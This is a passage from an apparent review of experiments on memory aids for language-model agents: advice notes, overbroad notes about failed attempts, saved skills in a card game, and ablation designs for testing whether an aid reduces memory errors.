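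Combining the two kinds of notes lost most of the saving. In one case, the facts named the right table, but the agent followed a plan in the advice that began by listing all the tables.

Advice helped more when the agent used a search method that scores every step and returns to the promising ones. With this method, advice raised success from 49.0 to 60.8 per cent on the same questions, and from 23.2 to 34.8 per cent on 69 questions about a network of facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failed most of those 69 questions in a single attempt. Li and Tao suggest that the scoring filters out bad advice before it can spoil an attempt.

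On the network questions, however, the advice may not have mattered. Li and Tao also tried a version with no advice, in which the agent saw only the other next steps it had just tried and their results. This version also scored 34.8 per cent and solved nine of the ten questions that advice had turned from wrong to right. Anything that made the agent try something different might have done the same. Seeing the other steps didn't help on the database questions, though.

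Seeing earlier proposals helped most with a simpler search method, which generates three possible next steps and keeps the best. Without this aid, the agent often proposed the same step three times, or apologised and gave up three times. When each proposal could draw on the ones before it, success rose from 7.2 to 27.5 per cent on the network questions and from 27.5 to 39.2 per cent on the database questions. A single ordinary attempt had also scored 39.2 per cent on the database questions, so there the aid only made up for a weakness of the search method.

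These results need some caution because Li and Tao made 23 comparisons, and only the rise from 7.2 to 27.5 per cent comes close to remaining significant after correction for that many. They also found no significant benefit from advice or facts on 89 computer-terminal tasks.

### When one note rules out too much

A true note can still mislead an agent. One of Li and Tao's questions was which founder of Facebook Jeff Bezos had influenced. A note from an earlier attempt correctly recorded that the database doesn't list influences under Facebook's founders, but Bezos's own entry does list the people he influenced. After reading the note, the agent avoided looking up influences at all.

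In *CALIMEM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in agents that choose training data for other models. The agent selects part of a dataset, trains a model on it, sees the score and tries a different selection. In one run, after filtering out uncertain examples, the agent rebalanced the data to give rare cell types a larger share. The score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent noted that rebalancing doesn't help and never tried it again.

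The trial showed only that rebalancing failed in combination with that filter, and perhaps not even that, since the drop was small and scores vary between training runs. Suppose there are five ways to combine rebalancing with other choices, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of helping. After one fails, there is still a 59 per cent chance that at least one of the other four would help. A note that rebalancing doesn't help, with no mention of the filter, would rule out those four as well.

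Notes on failed attempts keep an agent from repeating them, but a note that is too broad also stops the agent from trying things that might work. A developer who judges notes only by how many repeats they prevent would therefore favour notes that are too broad.

CaliMem addresses this by having the agent predict the score before each trial. In the example, an agent that expected a gain of 0.01 and saw a loss of 0.007 would have to explain the difference, and might suspect the filter. The example combines two different runs, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

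Li and colleagues tested notes and predictions separately, using Claude Opus 4.8 with 15 trials per task. The table shows the change in the final score, out of 100, compared with an agent that had neither.

| Aid | Predicting the effects of protein variants | Combining batches of cell data |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only | +0.44 | +1.71 |
| Predictions only | −0.09 | +0.54 |
| Notes and predictions | +0.98 | +3.36 |

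Notes helped even without predictions, so overbroad notes were still better than none on average. Predictions did little without notes, so the extra thought they require doesn't explain the whole gain. They seem to help mainly by correcting the agent's notes. But Li and colleagues again measured success. To show that the agent ruled out fewer good options, they would have had to count how often it returned to a strategy after one failure.

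### Notes that pass between sessions

When an agent starts a new session, it has only what its software saved from earlier ones. When the context fills up, the chemistry software described by Xie and colleagues keeps the instructions, the target molecule and a snapshot of the saved routes in context. It moves everything else to disk and leaves links that the agent can follow. After a run, a chemist can send comments and have the agent continue the search.

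*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes developers' published guidance on long-running agents as mostly qualitative and about coding. The paper tests saved notes in Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which a run takes hundreds of decisions. Its harness writes a new prompt for each decision, typically with about 5,000 tokens of instructions, rules and information about the current position. The harness can also add summaries of earlier games and "skills", which are strategic advice for particular situations.

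Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games with each version at the lowest difficulty.

| Version | Wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no saved notes | 3 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no saved notes | 4 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and hand-written skills | 6 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt and skills written from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, hand-written skills and summaries of earlier games | 6 | 82.1 |

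The fairest test of skills compares the second and third rows, because the first version also had a weaker prompt. Even the larger difference, between 3 wins and 6, could easily be chance. If the true win rates were 30 and 60 per cent, each version would have to play about 40 games for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Adding summaries of earlier games did not increase the number of wins.

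Every version used fresh prompts, so these results can't show whether fresh prompts are better than a growing history. Cheng and colleagues also ran two publicly available agents that keep a growing history, and each lost all five of its games. One agent's prompts reached about 500,000 tokens. But these agents also differed from the fresh-prompt versions in many other ways, and one often failed because it sent invalid commands to the game.

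A skill can also contain knowledge the agent never had, so an agent that plays better with expert advice may not be better at remembering its own mistakes. Cheng and colleagues didn't count repeated mistakes.

Notes saved with one model may not help another, which matters if a developer upgrades the model partway through a project. The skills and summaries developed with Gemini raised Qwen 3.6 27B's average score from 14.6 to 26.9 but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 41.3 to 33.8. Each average covers only five games, and neither model won any.

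In a separate test, the difficulty rose after each win. Agents that updated their notes after every game attempted levels 6 to 8, while the others stopped at levels 2 to 4. This fits with agents learning between sessions, but the highest level attempted also depends partly on luck and on how many games each agent plays. The software also tests some new skills before saving them, by comparing play with and without the skill three times. The skill must help at least twice and never do harm, which should keep out some of the kind of overbroad notes that cause problems for CaliMem's agents.

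### How to tell whether an aid repaired memory

A memory aid usually changes several things at once. It may add instructions, make the model think more, organise the task into steps and shorten the text, and any of these could raise the success rate without reducing memory errors. An experimenter can separate these effects by comparing the complete aid with versions that each lack one part.

| Comparison version | What it tests |
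|---|---|
| No notes, but the same total number of tokens, including those used to write notes | Whether extra computation explains the gain |
| The agent writes notes, but the harness deletes them before the next decision | Whether the thinking that goes into writing them is enough |
| Notes of the same length and format from an unrelated task | Whether the content matters |
| The same notes alongside the full history | Whether removing text matters |
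| The same notes with the record of one failure replaced by an irrelevant line | Whether that record prevents a repeat |

Some of the studies made one or two of these comparisons, but none made them all. Hu and colleagues kept the full history alongside the subgoals, and Zhu and colleagues compared the same number of attempts with and without summaries.

Changing the context budget can also test whether an aid works by restoring lost records, because such an aid should help most when the budget is small. Suppose an aid raises success from 40 to 60 per cent with 8,000 tokens, and from 70 to 80 per cent when the whole history fits. It adds 10 points even when nothing is missing, so restoring lost records probably accounts for only about half of the 20-point gain at the smaller budget. This is a rough estimate, because an agent that already succeeds 70 per cent of the time has less room to improve.

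The experimenter also has to count the error itself, which for repeated dead ends means how often the agent repeats a failed action when it has the chance. The total number of repeats would favour an agent that gives up early, as the smallest model did after training against loops.

To test for premature commitment, the experimenter could plant a wrong conclusion and measure how long the agent takes to drop it after seeing evidence against it. Other runs should start with a correct conclusion and present equally strong but misleading evidence against it. Otherwise, an aid that made the agent abandon every conclusion at the first contrary evidence would look like a success.

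Counting errors also provides more data than counting wins. A game in Cheng and colleagues' study typically involves 67 important decisions, so ten games offer hundreds of chances to observe a mistake. But decisions in the same game affect one another, so the analysis should compare error rates between games rather than treat each decision as a separate experiment.

Researchers can test an agent's notes separately from the agent that wrote them. Li and colleagues gave the notes to a fresh copy of the agent, which had to predict the scores of trials that came later in the original run. Its predictions for a given trial improved when the notes covered more of the run, perhaps partly because later notes describe trials more like the one being predicted. Comparing these predictions with those of a second copy that received only the list of past trials and scores would show whether the agent's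 conclusions helped, and whether any of them made the predictions worse.
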